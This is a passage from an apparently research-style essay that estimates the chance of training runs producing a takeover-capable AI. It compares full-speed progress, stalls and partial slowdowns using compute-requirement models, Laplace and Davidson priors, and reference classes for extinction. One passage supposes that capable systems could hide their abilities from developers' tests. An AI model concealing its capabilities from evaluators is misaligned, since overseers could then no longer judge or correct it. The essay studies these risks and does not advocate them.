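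The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) builds on this work but drops the comparison with brains. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace all the programmers at an AI company. The forecasters first set the requirement by extrapolating METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks an AI can complete, in human working time. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the forecast depends heavily on whether the trend is speeding up. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing only the parameter for this speedup could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

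In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began relying mostly on another measure, the speed-up that programmers get from AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that AI now makes coding twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. That difference then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it grows by about two orders of magnitude in that time.

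Extrapolating revenue or time horizons gives a similar date. The agreement is somewhat encouraging, but the forecasters chose the inputs and admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Such estimates also change quickly. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At fifteenfold annual growth, that shift corresponds to about one and a half orders of magnitude.

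### Forty runs at full speed

The running example assumes that the requirement is equally likely to be anywhere in the next four orders of magnitude, and that developers complete twenty frontier runs a year. It uses four orders of magnitude because that matches Davidson's best guess and leaves plenty of room beyond the estimate for an Automated Coder. The right number could easily be as low as two or as high as eight.

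The other input is how fast the frontier moves. On the Epoch AI figure given earlier, compute in frontier runs grows about fivefold a year. For algorithms, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that new techniques and better data make models three times cheaper to develop each year. Together that is fifteenfold growth, or 1.18 orders of magnitude a year. Two years cover 2.35 of the four orders of magnitude, so the chance that one of the forty runs crosses the threshold is

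$$\frac{2 \times \log_{10}(5 \times 3)}{4} \approx 59\%$$

A constant chance of 2.2% per run would give the same total. The total reaches one half after 34 runs, which span two orders of magnitude.

Other estimates of growth in effective compute differ more in how they split it between compute and algorithms than in the total. In METR's model, compute grows only 2.6-fold a year and algorithms improve fivefold. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the model, calls its inputs basically educated guesses. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. The highest figure in the table combines Epoch AI's estimate for compute with METR's for algorithms.

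| Growth of effective compute per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Chance over two years (40 runs) | Runs until the chance reaches one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.00 | 50% | 40 |
| 13x (compute 2.6x, algorithms 5x) | 1.11 | 56% | 36 |
| 15x (compute 5x, algorithms 3x) | 1.18 | 59% | 34 |
| 25x (compute 5x, algorithms 5x) | 1.40 | 70% | 29 |

The spread is modest because the chance depends on the logarithm of growth. The width of the range matters far more. If the requirement could be anywhere in the next eight orders of magnitude instead of four, the 59% chance would fall to 29%.

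The 2.2% chance per run is an average. The first run covers 0.059 orders of magnitude out of four, so it has a 1.5% chance of crossing the threshold. By the fortieth run, only 1.7 orders of magnitude remain, so a step of the same size has a 3.4% chance. If every run kept falling short, the chance per run would reach 100% within three and a half years, because the example implausibly assumes that the requirement can't lie beyond the fourth order of magnitude.

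In real forecasts, the chance per run often falls over time instead, because forecasters allow for the possibility that the requirement is very far away. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible. At twenty runs a year, that is about 1.3% per run until 2030 and 0.7% afterwards. An Automated Coder is a different milestone from a takeover-capable system, but the pattern is more believable than the one in the running example, because if AI hasn't reached a milestone by the time many forecasters expected, the milestone is probably harder than they thought.

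The 59% doesn't depend on the number of runs. If developers completed only five runs a year but still covered 2.35 orders of magnitude in two years, the ten runs would carry the same total chance, with about 8.5% for each run. When the frontier moves quickly, the number of runs affects how the risk is divided among them but indicates little about its total size.

A better algorithm raises capability only after developers use it in a training run. The AI Futures Project added this constraint to its model in its August update, and the change makes very fast progress less likely. If a company stops training for a year while its researchers keep working, their improvements accumulate, and the next run raises capability in one large step instead of twenty small ones.

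Progress could also speed up. In Kwa's model, AI automates a growing share of AI research, which brings better algorithms sooner. That share reaches 99% in 2032 in his median case. He argues that any reasonable model predicts superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless people deliberately slow progress or it hits a wall, meaning that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and laboratories find nothing new to spend their resources on.

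### Forty runs in a complete stall

Now suppose that progress stops completely. Developers still complete twenty frontier runs a year, but with no more compute and no better algorithms, so the average model is no better than before. Results still vary a little, even between runs of the same recipe, but a run can now extend the frontier only by being luckier than every run before it.

Let $\sigma$ be the scatter between runs, meaning the standard deviation of their results in orders of magnitude of effective compute. If the results follow a normal distribution, the best of $n$ runs is on average $m_n$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m_{20}$ is 1.87 and $m_{60}$ is 2.32. So if developers have already done twenty runs at this level, forty more raise the expected record by

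$$\sigma\,(m_{60} - m_{20}) = 0.1 \times (2.32 - 1.87) \approx 0.045$$

when the scatter is 0.1, which means that a typical run differs from the average by about 25% in effective compute. Dividing by the four orders of magnitude where the requirement might lie gives a total chance of 1.1%. At full speed the same number of runs carried 59%.

The chance is so small because records become rare. The 21st run has a one-in-21 chance of being the best so far, and the 60th has a one-in-60 chance. The forty runs produce about one new record on average, with a one-in-three chance of none. Records also tend to beat the previous best only slightly. Extending the stall to ten years, with 200 more runs, raises the total chance to only 2.3%, about the same as the chance from a single average run at full speed.

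The first runs of a stall are the most dangerous. If developers had completed only one run at the new level before progress stopped, that run might easily have been unlucky, and forty more would raise the expected record by 0.22 orders of magnitude. The chance of crossing the threshold would then be 5.4%. This case is probably closer to what would happen if rapid progress stopped abruptly, since few earlier runs would have used the latest recipe.

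If the requirement model is right, a laboratory that trains twenty models a year therefore runs less risk when the models have stopped getting better. In the running example, the chance of crossing the threshold over two years is roughly fifty times smaller. In a partial slowdown the frontier still advances, and even a slow advance can easily outweigh the scatter. At a tenth of full speed, the frontier would advance 0.24 orders of magnitude in two years, and the chance of crossing the threshold would be about 6%.

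### How much real runs vary

A scatter of 0.1 is a guess. Frontier runs are so expensive that companies have little reason to repeat one just to measure how much the results vary, so any estimate has to come from comparing models that also differ in other ways.

One clue to how much training runs vary is that Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, or 0.34 orders of magnitude. Part of this error comes from benchmark noise and part from developers using different recipes. Repeated runs of one recipe should vary less, so 0.34 is better read as a cautious high value than as an estimate.

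| Scatter between runs (orders of magnitude) | Chance over 40 runs, after 20 at the same level | Chance over 40 runs, after one at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 5.4% |
| 0.34 | 3.8% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5.7% | 27% |

The last column shows that the conclusion about stalls can be much weaker. If scatter is large and the stall has just begun, the chance of crossing the threshold within two years is a third or even half of the chance at full speed. This chance falls quickly after that as the lucky results come in.

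Scatter can also be measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 in August 2026, rising by 15 points a year, and treats the score as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, one order of magnitude is worth about 13 points. The average run at full speed then adds three-quarters of a point, a scatter of 0.1 orders of magnitude is 1.3 points, and the forty runs in a stall raise the expected record by about 0.6 points.

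Actual progress is less even than three-quarters of a point per run. Surveys of Anthropic's employees gave a coding speed-up of 1.25 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project judged that Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend on the index, and lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months to correct for this. At that slower rate the same gain would have taken about a year, so the correction implies that Mythos Preview arrived five or six months early. That lead is worth about 7 points on the index, or half an order of magnitude.

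In the running example, an extra jump of that size has about a 13% chance of crossing the threshold, as much as nine average runs combined. However, the jump is poor evidence of how much runs vary by chance, because Anthropic may have intended the model to be a large step and increased its scale accordingly. A complete stall would rule out planned jumps like this, but the random variation would remain.

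Differences between companies also aren't part of the random scatter between runs. The AI Futures Project cites an analysis in which Chinese models are about seven months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, behind the leading American ones on the index. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.1 orders of magnitude, a developer that far behind would need a run seven standard deviations above its own average to match the average leading run. Its runs would therefore add almost nothing to the chance of crossing the threshold during a stall, no matter how many it completes.

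Average scores could also hide variation in the abilities that a takeover would need. Two models with the same score on the index might differ a lot in hacking or long-range planning. Pachocki's remark that OpenAI couldn't predict which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity also suggests this. The scatter in takeover capability may therefore be larger than the scatter in the index, and nobody can measure it directly without a test for that capability.

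### If the missing ingredient is a new method

All of these figures assume that enough effective compute would produce a system that crosses the threshold. Davidson says his framework assumes developers will reach human-level AI by improving and scaling up existing approaches, and leaves out the discovery of a new paradigm. Such a discovery could let a run cross the threshold with no more compute than the previous run. The AI Futures Project writes that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

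Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most of the sceptics' claims about what the current approach to AI cannot do, because AI has overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. He does take seriously that today's models learn little from experience after training and need far more data than people do. But he isn't sure that AI must overcome either limit to automate its own research, and he expects such breakthroughs soon after research is automated. Kwa counts four things that developers have already scaled up, including pretraining and reinforcement learning, and thinks that one or two more could keep progress going.

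Suppose there is an even chance that scale is enough, as in the running example, and an even chance that a takeover-capable system needs a new method. Suppose also that researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding the method, and that the first run to use it crosses the threshold. Over two years the method half contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times (1 - 0.9^2) = 9.5\%$$

whether or not compute is growing. At full speed the total is then 39%, and in a complete stall it is 10%. The stall still cuts the risk by a factor of four, which is a long way from the factor of fifty in the pure requirement model.

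Almost all of the danger in that stall comes from new ideas, so the number of large runs is again a poor guide to it. The danger depends on how many people are looking for a new method and how many small experiments they can run. The 10% would change in a slowdown. If progress stopped because researchers had run out of ideas, it should be lower, but if progress stopped because chips were scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that need fewer chips.

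### If capability emerges gradually

A requirement implies a definite point at which a system becomes takeover-capable. Some forecasters use a smooth curve instead. The economic model *GATE* (2025) relates the stock of effective compute to the range of tasks that AI can automate and to how many digital workers are available for them. In METR's model, the share $f$ of AI research tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve:

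$$f = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v(\ln E - \ln E_{1/2})}}$$

Here $E$ is effective compute, $E_{1/2}$ is the amount at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ sets how steep the curve is. Kwa's range for $v$ implies that raising the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and there are twenty runs a year, that increase takes between 11 and 31 runs.

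Nobody has measured such a curve for takeover. If a system's chance of success followed a curve of this shape, the run that crosses the threshold might raise that chance only from 49% to 50%. The 11 to 31 runs before it would have produced systems with success chances between 27% and 50%. The requirement model counts none of those systems, although most people would find a 40% chance of losing control to an AI intolerable.

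A takeover may also be harder than the average task it involves. If it depends on a few skills in which people remain better, AI might have to be able to do nearly everything before an attempt could succeed. Going from 50% to 99% on METR's curve takes about 50 to 140 runs at full speed. The AI Futures Project's curve for coding levels off above 100% (at 105% by default), so AI can do every coding task with a finite amount of compute. Kwa's curve only approaches 100%, so no finite amount of compute would be enough if a takeover required every skill.

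If a system's chance of succeeding at takeover rises smoothly as AI progresses, it matters a great deal where progress stalls. If it stalls when that chance is 1%, further runs will produce more systems that would almost certainly fail. If it stalls at 40%, each further run would produce a system with about a 40% chance of succeeding if it tried, even though under the requirement model there is only about a 1% chance that the next forty runs produce a takeover-capable system.

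## What a record of safe training runs tells us

Companies have finished many frontier training runs, and none has led to an AI takeover. Most people would take some comfort from that, just as they trust a bridge more after it has carried traffic for fifty years. The estimates in the previous section started from a guess about how much effective compute a takeover-capable system would need. Estimating the chance per run from the record of safe runs avoids that guess but requires others. One of these, the choice of what to count as a trial, largely determines whether a slowdown makes any difference in the resulting estimate.

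### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that before any observations, every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Under these assumptions, the chance of another sunrise after $N$ sunrises is $(N+1)/(N+2)$. Using the share of past days with a sunrise would instead give 100%, even after only three days.

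The same rule gives a chance for something that has never happened. After $n$ trials without a success, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

It is as if the observer had seen one success and one failure before the count began.

Suppose laboratories have completed a hundred frontier runs without producing a takeover-capable system. Laplace's rule gives the next run a chance of 1/102, close to the 1% placeholder used earlier. Each further safe run lowers the figure slightly, and the total chance over the next $m$ runs is

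$$P = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

The chance that the clean record ends is 28% over the next forty runs and about 50% over the next hundred. The rule gives roughly even odds that a clean record of any length will end before it doubles.

This is a gloomy conclusion to draw from a spotless record, and it follows mostly from the rule's starting assumption that the first trial has a 50% chance of success. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, applies the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research began as a field at Dartmouth College in 1956. By Laplace's rule, its founders should have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten. Sixty-four years of failure bring the annual chance down to 1/66, but that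 still adds up to 20% for the years from 2021 to 2036, which is too high because the starting estimate was far too high.

The 91% also depends on the length chosen for a trial. If a trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of AGI in the first decade is 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance is 99%. Training runs have the same problem, because it isn't always clear what counts as one run. But the effect shrinks as the record grows. After twenty safe runs, the rule gives a 49% chance of a takeover-capable system in the next twenty. Counting each run as five raises that only to 50%.

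### A prior with four adjustable inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's picture of repeated trials with a constant, unknown chance of success, but lets the forecaster choose four inputs.

The most important input is the first-trial probability, $1/X$, which Laplace's rule fixes at one half. Davidson estimates it from the history of comparable efforts, treating a year of research as one trial. He lists eleven ambitious achievements in science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years, and lowers his estimate because the list leaves out failures. Mathematicians have about a 1-in-170 chance each year of resolving a given notable open conjecture. Perhaps two technological changes in history were as large as AGI would be, which suggests a chance of less than 1 in 130 a year. He settles on 1/300, considers anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable, and admits that all of these arguments are fairly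 weak.

The number of virtual successes, $v$, controls how much each failure lowers the estimate. After $n$ failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

$$\frac{1}{X + n/v}$$

If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred trials then fail, the chance of success on the next trial falls to 1/200 with one virtual success ($v = 1$), 1/110 with ten, and 1/1100 with a tenth of one. A high $v$ suits someone who already knows roughly how hard the task is. If $v$ is infinite, the chance stays at $1/X$ however many trials fail, as in the simple formula for $n$ runs. A low $v$ suits someone who thinks the task is either very easy or very hard, because a few failures are then strong evidence that it is hard. Davidson prefers values between a half and one for AGI. For training runs, $v$ should probably depend on how similar the runs are. If a laboratory trains twenty near-copies of one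 model, the first few results provide most of the evidence, so $v$ should be low.

With one virtual success the formula becomes especially simple. The chance on the next trial is $1/(X+n)$, and the chance of at least one success in the next $m$ trials is

$$P = \frac{m}{X+n+m-1}$$

There is an even chance of success within the first $X-1$ trials, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 amounts to guessing that AGI takes about 300 years. Epoch AI stresses in its explainer that $1/(X+n)$ is a belief about the chance of success, and that the chance itself stays the same throughout.

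The forecaster also has to choose a date from which to start counting failures. Davidson mostly uses 1956. Starting in 2000, when computers about as powerful as the brain first became affordable, makes little difference to his result. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, reduces it to almost zero. He considers that lower result misleading, because a year in antiquity brought far less technical progress than a year today. When he weights the years by progress or population, the 7,000 years before 1956 count as only about 140 to 220 trials.

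A record of safe training runs should exclude models that could not have posed a threat. People have trained neural networks since the 1950s, and someone who counted every one could claim millions of safe trials. Nearly all of those networks were far too small to threaten anyone, so the fact that they didn't take over is no evidence about whether a frontier model would.

The last input is the trial definition. With calendar years as trials, 64 failures by 2020 and 16 more years to go, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

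$$\frac{16}{300+64+16-1} = \frac{16}{379} \approx 4.2\%$$

The first-trial probability has by far the largest effect on this figure. The chance is 1.5% if that probability is 1/1000 and 8.9% if it is 1/100. The 64 years of failure matter less, because someone who expects a task to take three centuries learns little from the first 64 years. Without those years of failure, the first formula would give about 5%.

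### From 4% to 8%, and what later forecasters think

The number of AI researchers and the compute they use have both grown quickly, so Davidson repeats the calculation with two other kinds of trial. One is a 1% rise in the total years researchers have spent on AI. The other is the compute trial mentioned earlier, a 1% rise in the largest run's compute. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rises to 8% with research trials and 15% with compute trials.

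To combine the three, he starts with a 30% weight on each and leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built. He then shifts weight away from the assumptions that made the absence of AGI by 2020 most surprising. His overall estimate is about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

If someone allows that AGI might be impossible, starting with a higher estimate of its chances can leave them with a lower one after many years of failure. Suppose that in 1956 someone gave a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and, if it is possible, a 1/50 chance that it would arrive in the first year. By 2020 they should have put 7.9% on AGI by 2036. Someone who had started from 1/10 instead of 1/50 should have ended up at 5.9%, because so many failures would have convinced them that AGI is probably impossible.

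These figures are now mostly of historical interest because forecasters now expect much faster progress. Halstead gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, and Kwa's median for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. Those milestones are easier to reach than AGI, but the difference is still large, since Davidson's central estimate was only a 20% chance of AGI by 2100.

Much of the difference comes from evidence that he deliberately left out. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only annual reports on the resources going into AI research and whether AGI had been built yet. They would know nothing about what AI systems can do, which is the main evidence later forecasters use.

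Compute also grew faster than he allowed for. In his conservative case, the largest run of 2036 costs \$100 million, which at his projected prices buys about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 already used about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. But some of his window has passed without AGI, and he calculated in advance that if there was none by 2025, his 8% should fall to 4.6%, largely because eleven years would remain instead of sixteen.

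Davidson's method concerns AGI, so applying it to takeover-capable systems extends it to a different milestone. He concedes that the judgements behind his first-trial probability are too coarse to reflect small changes in the milestone. His figures may therefore roughly apply to takeover-capable systems, but with even more uncertainty than he attached to them.

### What a slowdown does to each kind of trial

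A slowdown would affect Davidson's three kinds of trial very differently, though he wasn't writing about slowdowns. In a stall, calendar-year trials would continue at the same rate unless research stopped altogether. Compute trials would stop, and research trials would slow down. If the number of researchers levels off, total research effort still grows, but by a smaller percentage each year.

If compute grows fivefold a year, the number of compute trials in a year is

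$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 1.01} \approx 162$$

With twofold growth there are 70, with growth of 10% about ten, and with no growth none.

The table below is an illustrative calculation that uses Davidson's central inputs and starts at the end of 2026. He converts between research trials and compute trials by assuming that a typical field's accumulated research grows 4.3% a year, and that one doubling of research is worth about five doublings of compute. His guess of about 300 years corresponds to roughly 1,270 research trials or 6,300 compute trials. If Grok 4 is still the largest run, about 4,800 compute trials have already failed. In the stall, the number of researchers and the size of the largest run stay constant.

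| What counts as a trial | Trials per year at recent growth | Chance of AGI over two years at recent growth | Chance over two years of a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| A 1% rise in total research | 10 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| A 1% rise in the largest run's compute | 162 | 2.8% | 0% |

Even the highest figure is far below the 59% that the running example gave for two years at full speed. That example placed the threshold within the next four orders of magnitude, while Davidson's inputs spread it over dozens. The right-hand column is more informative than the risk levels, and it shows that a stall removes all, a little or none of the risk, depending on the trial.

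Someone who can't decide between the definitions could start with equal weights and adjust them for the failures so far. The chance over two years is then about 1.3% at recent growth and 0.5% in a stall, so the stall cuts the risk by a factor of two or three. In the requirement model, the stall cut it by a factor of fifty, or four if there was an even chance that the missing ingredient was a new method. Much of the disagreement about stalls is therefore about how much of the danger depends on scale.

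Counting training runs as trials works like counting years. If a laboratory steadily trains twenty models a year, each run stands for about 18 days, whether or not the models improve. If a funding shortage cuts that to five models a year, the estimated annual risk falls by about three-quarters, even if each of the five is a bigger advance than any of the twenty would have been.

Counting runs also makes a stall look too reassuring afterwards. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 per run and a hundred runs have been safe, so the next has a 1/200 chance of producing a takeover-capable system. Developers then spend ten years training 200 more models of the same size, all safely. If each run counts as a trial, the chance on the next run halves to 1/400, but if only increases in compute count, it stays the same because nobody has tried anything larger. A company that ended the stall with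 a run ten times the size could cite 300 safe runs, but none of them would have tested what happens at that size.

Training runs are a poor choice of trial when a laboratory repeats one recipe at one scale. Years are easier to defend as trials if a takeover-capable system still requires an idea that could occur to someone at any time, though research effort would be a better measure than years.

### Whether "first trial" means anything

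The first trial of AI research is much harder to identify than the first toss of a coin. Nobody could have built AGI in 1956, so a method that gives the first year the highest chance of success looks wrong. Time, research and compute are also continuous, so any division into trials is arbitrary. If the first trial isn't a real event, it is hard to see what its probability could refer to.

Davidson answers this at length in his Appendix 12. There he stops treating the trials as real events and asks only how the framework spreads probability over the total effort that AGI might take. With one virtual success, the probability that the $n$th unit of effort is the one that produces AGI is

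$$P(n) = \frac{X-1}{(X+n-2)(X+n-1)}$$

This is a curve that starts at $1/X$, the first-trial probability, and declines, slowly at first. Forecasters can set this probability by judging the chance of AGI over a longer period. For example, 1/300 per year gives a 25% chance of AGI within a century. Someone who prefers monthly trials can choose the monthly figure that also gives 25% within a century, about 1/3600. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 4.2%, as before.

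Davidson also tests whether a differently shaped curve would change the result. If the curve stayed flat until 2036 instead of declining, the 4.2% would become 5.3%. He then tries a model in which AGI requires a hundred separate achievements, which makes early success almost impossible. With the chance of AGI in the first century still set at 25%, this model gives 6.9%. He suspects that no reasonable alternative would change his result by more than a factor of two, but admits that the argument isn't conclusive and lists eleven other distributions that he looked at only briefly.

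The defence works against the complaint that the size of a trial is arbitrary, though it helps much less with deciding what to measure. Switching from years to months doesn't change the forecast, but switching from years to compute raises it from 4% to 15%, or lowers it to zero during a stall. Training runs are an especially awkward unit because one may extend the frontier by half an order of magnitude and the next may not extend it at all.

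### How much n safe runs can rule out

A simpler approach avoids priors altogether and asks how high the chance per run could be before a clean record became surprising. For independent runs, setting the chance of a clean record, $(1-p)^n$, to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So a hundred safe runs bound the chance per run at about 3%, with 95% confidence. If the true chance were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty such records would be clean.

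A 3% upper bound on the chance per run is weak. If the chance really were 3%, another hundred runs would have a 95% chance of producing a takeover-capable system, so a hundred safe runs don't show that the next hundred will probably be safe. At twenty runs a year, lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 safe runs over fifteen years, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 over 150 years.

A prior can tighten the limit. If Davidson's prior of 1/300 applied to each run, a hundred safe runs would leave a 95% probability that $p$ is below 0.75%. But the prior alone gives a 95% probability that $p$ is below 1%, so the hundred runs add very little.

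The 3/n bound also applies only to runs like those in the record. At the full-speed rates of the running example, a hundred runs take five years, and the last uses several hundred thousand times as much effective compute as the first, so most of the record comes from much weaker models. During a stall the runs are more alike, so the record is a better guide to the next run of the same kind. But similar runs also share most of what could go wrong, so a hundred of them may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent tests.

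People can disagree about whether a safe run is good news, depending on whether they think some amount of effort would almost certainly be enough to produce a takeover-capable system. In the running example, which assumes such an endpoint, each safe step at full speed makes the next one more dangerous because less of the range remains. In Davidson's framework, a safe run counts as a failed trial, which suggests that the task is harder than expected, so the next trial looks less likely to succeed. Davidson acknowledges that his framework handles an endpoint badly. If 90% of the probability has to fall between 10²⁰ and 10⁴⁰ FLOP, the framework puts more than half of it in the first three of those twenty orders of magnitude. For anyone who believes in an endpoint, he recommends spreading the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude, as the running example does.

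All of this takes for granted that developers would recognise a takeover-capable system even if it never tried to take control. If a developer's tests would detect a takeover-capable system with probability $d$, and each run is tested separately, the bound becomes

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{dn}$$

If the tests detect a capable system half the time, a hundred clean results put an upper limit of 6% on the chance per run, instead of 3%. If capable systems can reliably hide what they can do, $d$ is close to zero, and even a very long record puts no useful limit on $p$.

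### Reference classes for AI takeover

With so little direct evidence, forecasters can look for events that an AI takeover might resemble. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects several reference classes for the effects of superhuman AGI. The table shows some of its results for human extinction over fifty years. The averages give less weight to comparisons that Freitas-Groff finds less convincing.

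| Reference class | What he counts | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects | almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | A system that kills everyone | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids | Human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

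Freitas-Groff combines the classes in different ways and gets a chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from 0.03% to 4%. The high figures depend heavily on the comparison with what humans have done to other animals. That comparison is common in arguments about AI risk, though AGI may differ from a new species in important ways. He describes the exercise as rough and encourages readers to adjust the results.

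He also gives figures for what he calls takeover, from 5% to 60% with averages of about 16% to 26%. These estimate the share of humanity's resources that AGI would end up controlling, not the chance that it seizes control. In one of his comparisons, governments and corporations hold an average of about 20% of the resources he looks at, which few people would call a takeover. He expects the risk of an existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, to fall between his figures for extinction and for control of resources.

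None of these numbers can be used as the chance per run. They concern what superhuman AGI would do, so they mostly apply to the later steps, after a run has produced a dangerous system. Multiplying them by the number of training runs would count the same danger repeatedly.

The row for threatening inventions is the closest to a record of safe runs, because humanity has survived every such invention. Freitas-Groff uses a prior with half a virtual success and half a virtual failure, which puts the risk from the next invention at $0.5/(n+1)$ after $n$ safe ones. He counts both individual inventions and broader categories of them. His lowest estimate, 0.6%, corresponds to a clean record of about 81 entries, and his highest, 6.3%, to about seven. Grouping much the same history into fewer entries therefore raises the estimated risk tenfold. He also calculates that the risk would have to be above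 5.5% for the longer record to be less than 1% likely, and above 49% for the shorter one.

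## When progress slows for lack of money, chips or ideas

The estimates so far compared full speed with a complete stall. An AI winter would probably fall in between, because developers would still have some money, new chips and new ideas. The risk over the next forty training runs depends heavily on which of these is in short supply.

### What each shortage stops

A shortage of money limits the size and number of runs. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay, estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems grows about 3.55-fold a year. Cheaper computing accounts for only 1.4-fold of this, and rising budgets for the rest. At that pace the largest system would cost \$140 billion in 2028 and \$770 billion in 2030. According to the essay, probably no one would pay that much in 2030 unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once budgets stop rising, only the 1.4-fold growth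 remains. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years.

Growth in compute can also slow while investors remain confident. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will expand in steps and wait to see each step's returns. Larger steps take longer. Renting chips takes almost no time, while building a data centre takes one to two years and building a chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the wait, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Laboratories could protect their training runs for a year or two by taking compute from other uses.

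A shortage of chips limits growth whatever the budget. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all of the world's leading AI chips, and they already take up about half of its most advanced capacity, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. If AI chip output doubled once more, it would use up that capacity and could then grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. That might allow just 20% more chips a year from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, AI compute would grow by about 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently. But companies would keep their existing chips, so they could go on training as many models as before.

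A shortage of electricity leaves new chips idle. At current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would need 40%. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it. A shortage therefore seems more likely to delay progress than to stop it.

A shortage of data or ideas reduces the gain from each run rather than the number of runs. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that a very large run in 2026 would ideally use about 400 trillion tokens of text, if the model used only a small part of its network at a time. Common Crawl, a huge archive of the web, held roughly 240 trillion tokens before 2023, much of it poor text. Developers can repeat good text about five times with little loss, but a run of the size expected in 2028 would need 1,400 trillion tokens. 80,000 Hours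 thinks reinforcement learning largely solves this problem, because a model can attempt a hundred thousand maths problems and developers can train the next model on the correct solutions. This works best where answers are easy to check.

### The two earlier winters

Money and jobs in AI disappeared during two periods known as AI winters. The first came in the mid-1970s, after the British and American governments cut grants for research that had fallen short of its promises. The second began in the late 1980s, when companies lost interest in expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) and in the specialised computers that ran them.

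Computing kept getting cheaper and researchers kept producing new ideas through past AI slowdowns. Davidson notes that the compute used for the largest AI systems rose significantly over the six decades to 2020, mostly because chips improved. 80,000 Hours describes AI as "famously dead" in the early 2000s, but deep learning, the method behind today's models, grew out of insights from the 1970s and 1980s once there was enough data and computing power to use them.

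A funding winter therefore delays large training runs but doesn't rule them out. If computing power per dollar rises 1.4-fold a year and a budget halves at the start of a seven-year winter, the halved budget will buy about five times as much compute at the end as the full budget did before the winter. But a funding winter would slow progress more sharply now than it did in the past. Rising budgets now provide almost three-quarters of the growth in the largest training systems, measured in orders of magnitude, and that part of the growth would stop at once.

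### Forty runs at partial speed

Take the running example again, with four orders of magnitude where the threshold might lie and twenty runs a year. Suppose that compute stops growing but algorithms still improve threefold a year. The chance that one of the next forty runs crosses the threshold is then

$$\frac{2 \times \log_{10} 3}{4} \approx 24\%$$

or about 0.7% per run on average. The table compares this with other slowdowns.

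| What happens | Growth per year (compute, algorithms) | Chance over 40 runs | Average chance per run | Runs until the chance reaches one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5x, 3x | 59% | 2.2% | 34 |
| Algorithms stop improving | 5x, none | 35% | 1.1% | 57 |
| Budgets level off | 1.4x, 3x | 31% | 0.9% | 64 |
| Compute stops growing | none, 3x | 24% | 0.7% | 84 |
| Budgets level off and algorithms slow in proportion | 1.4x, 1.26x | 12% | 0.3% | 163 |

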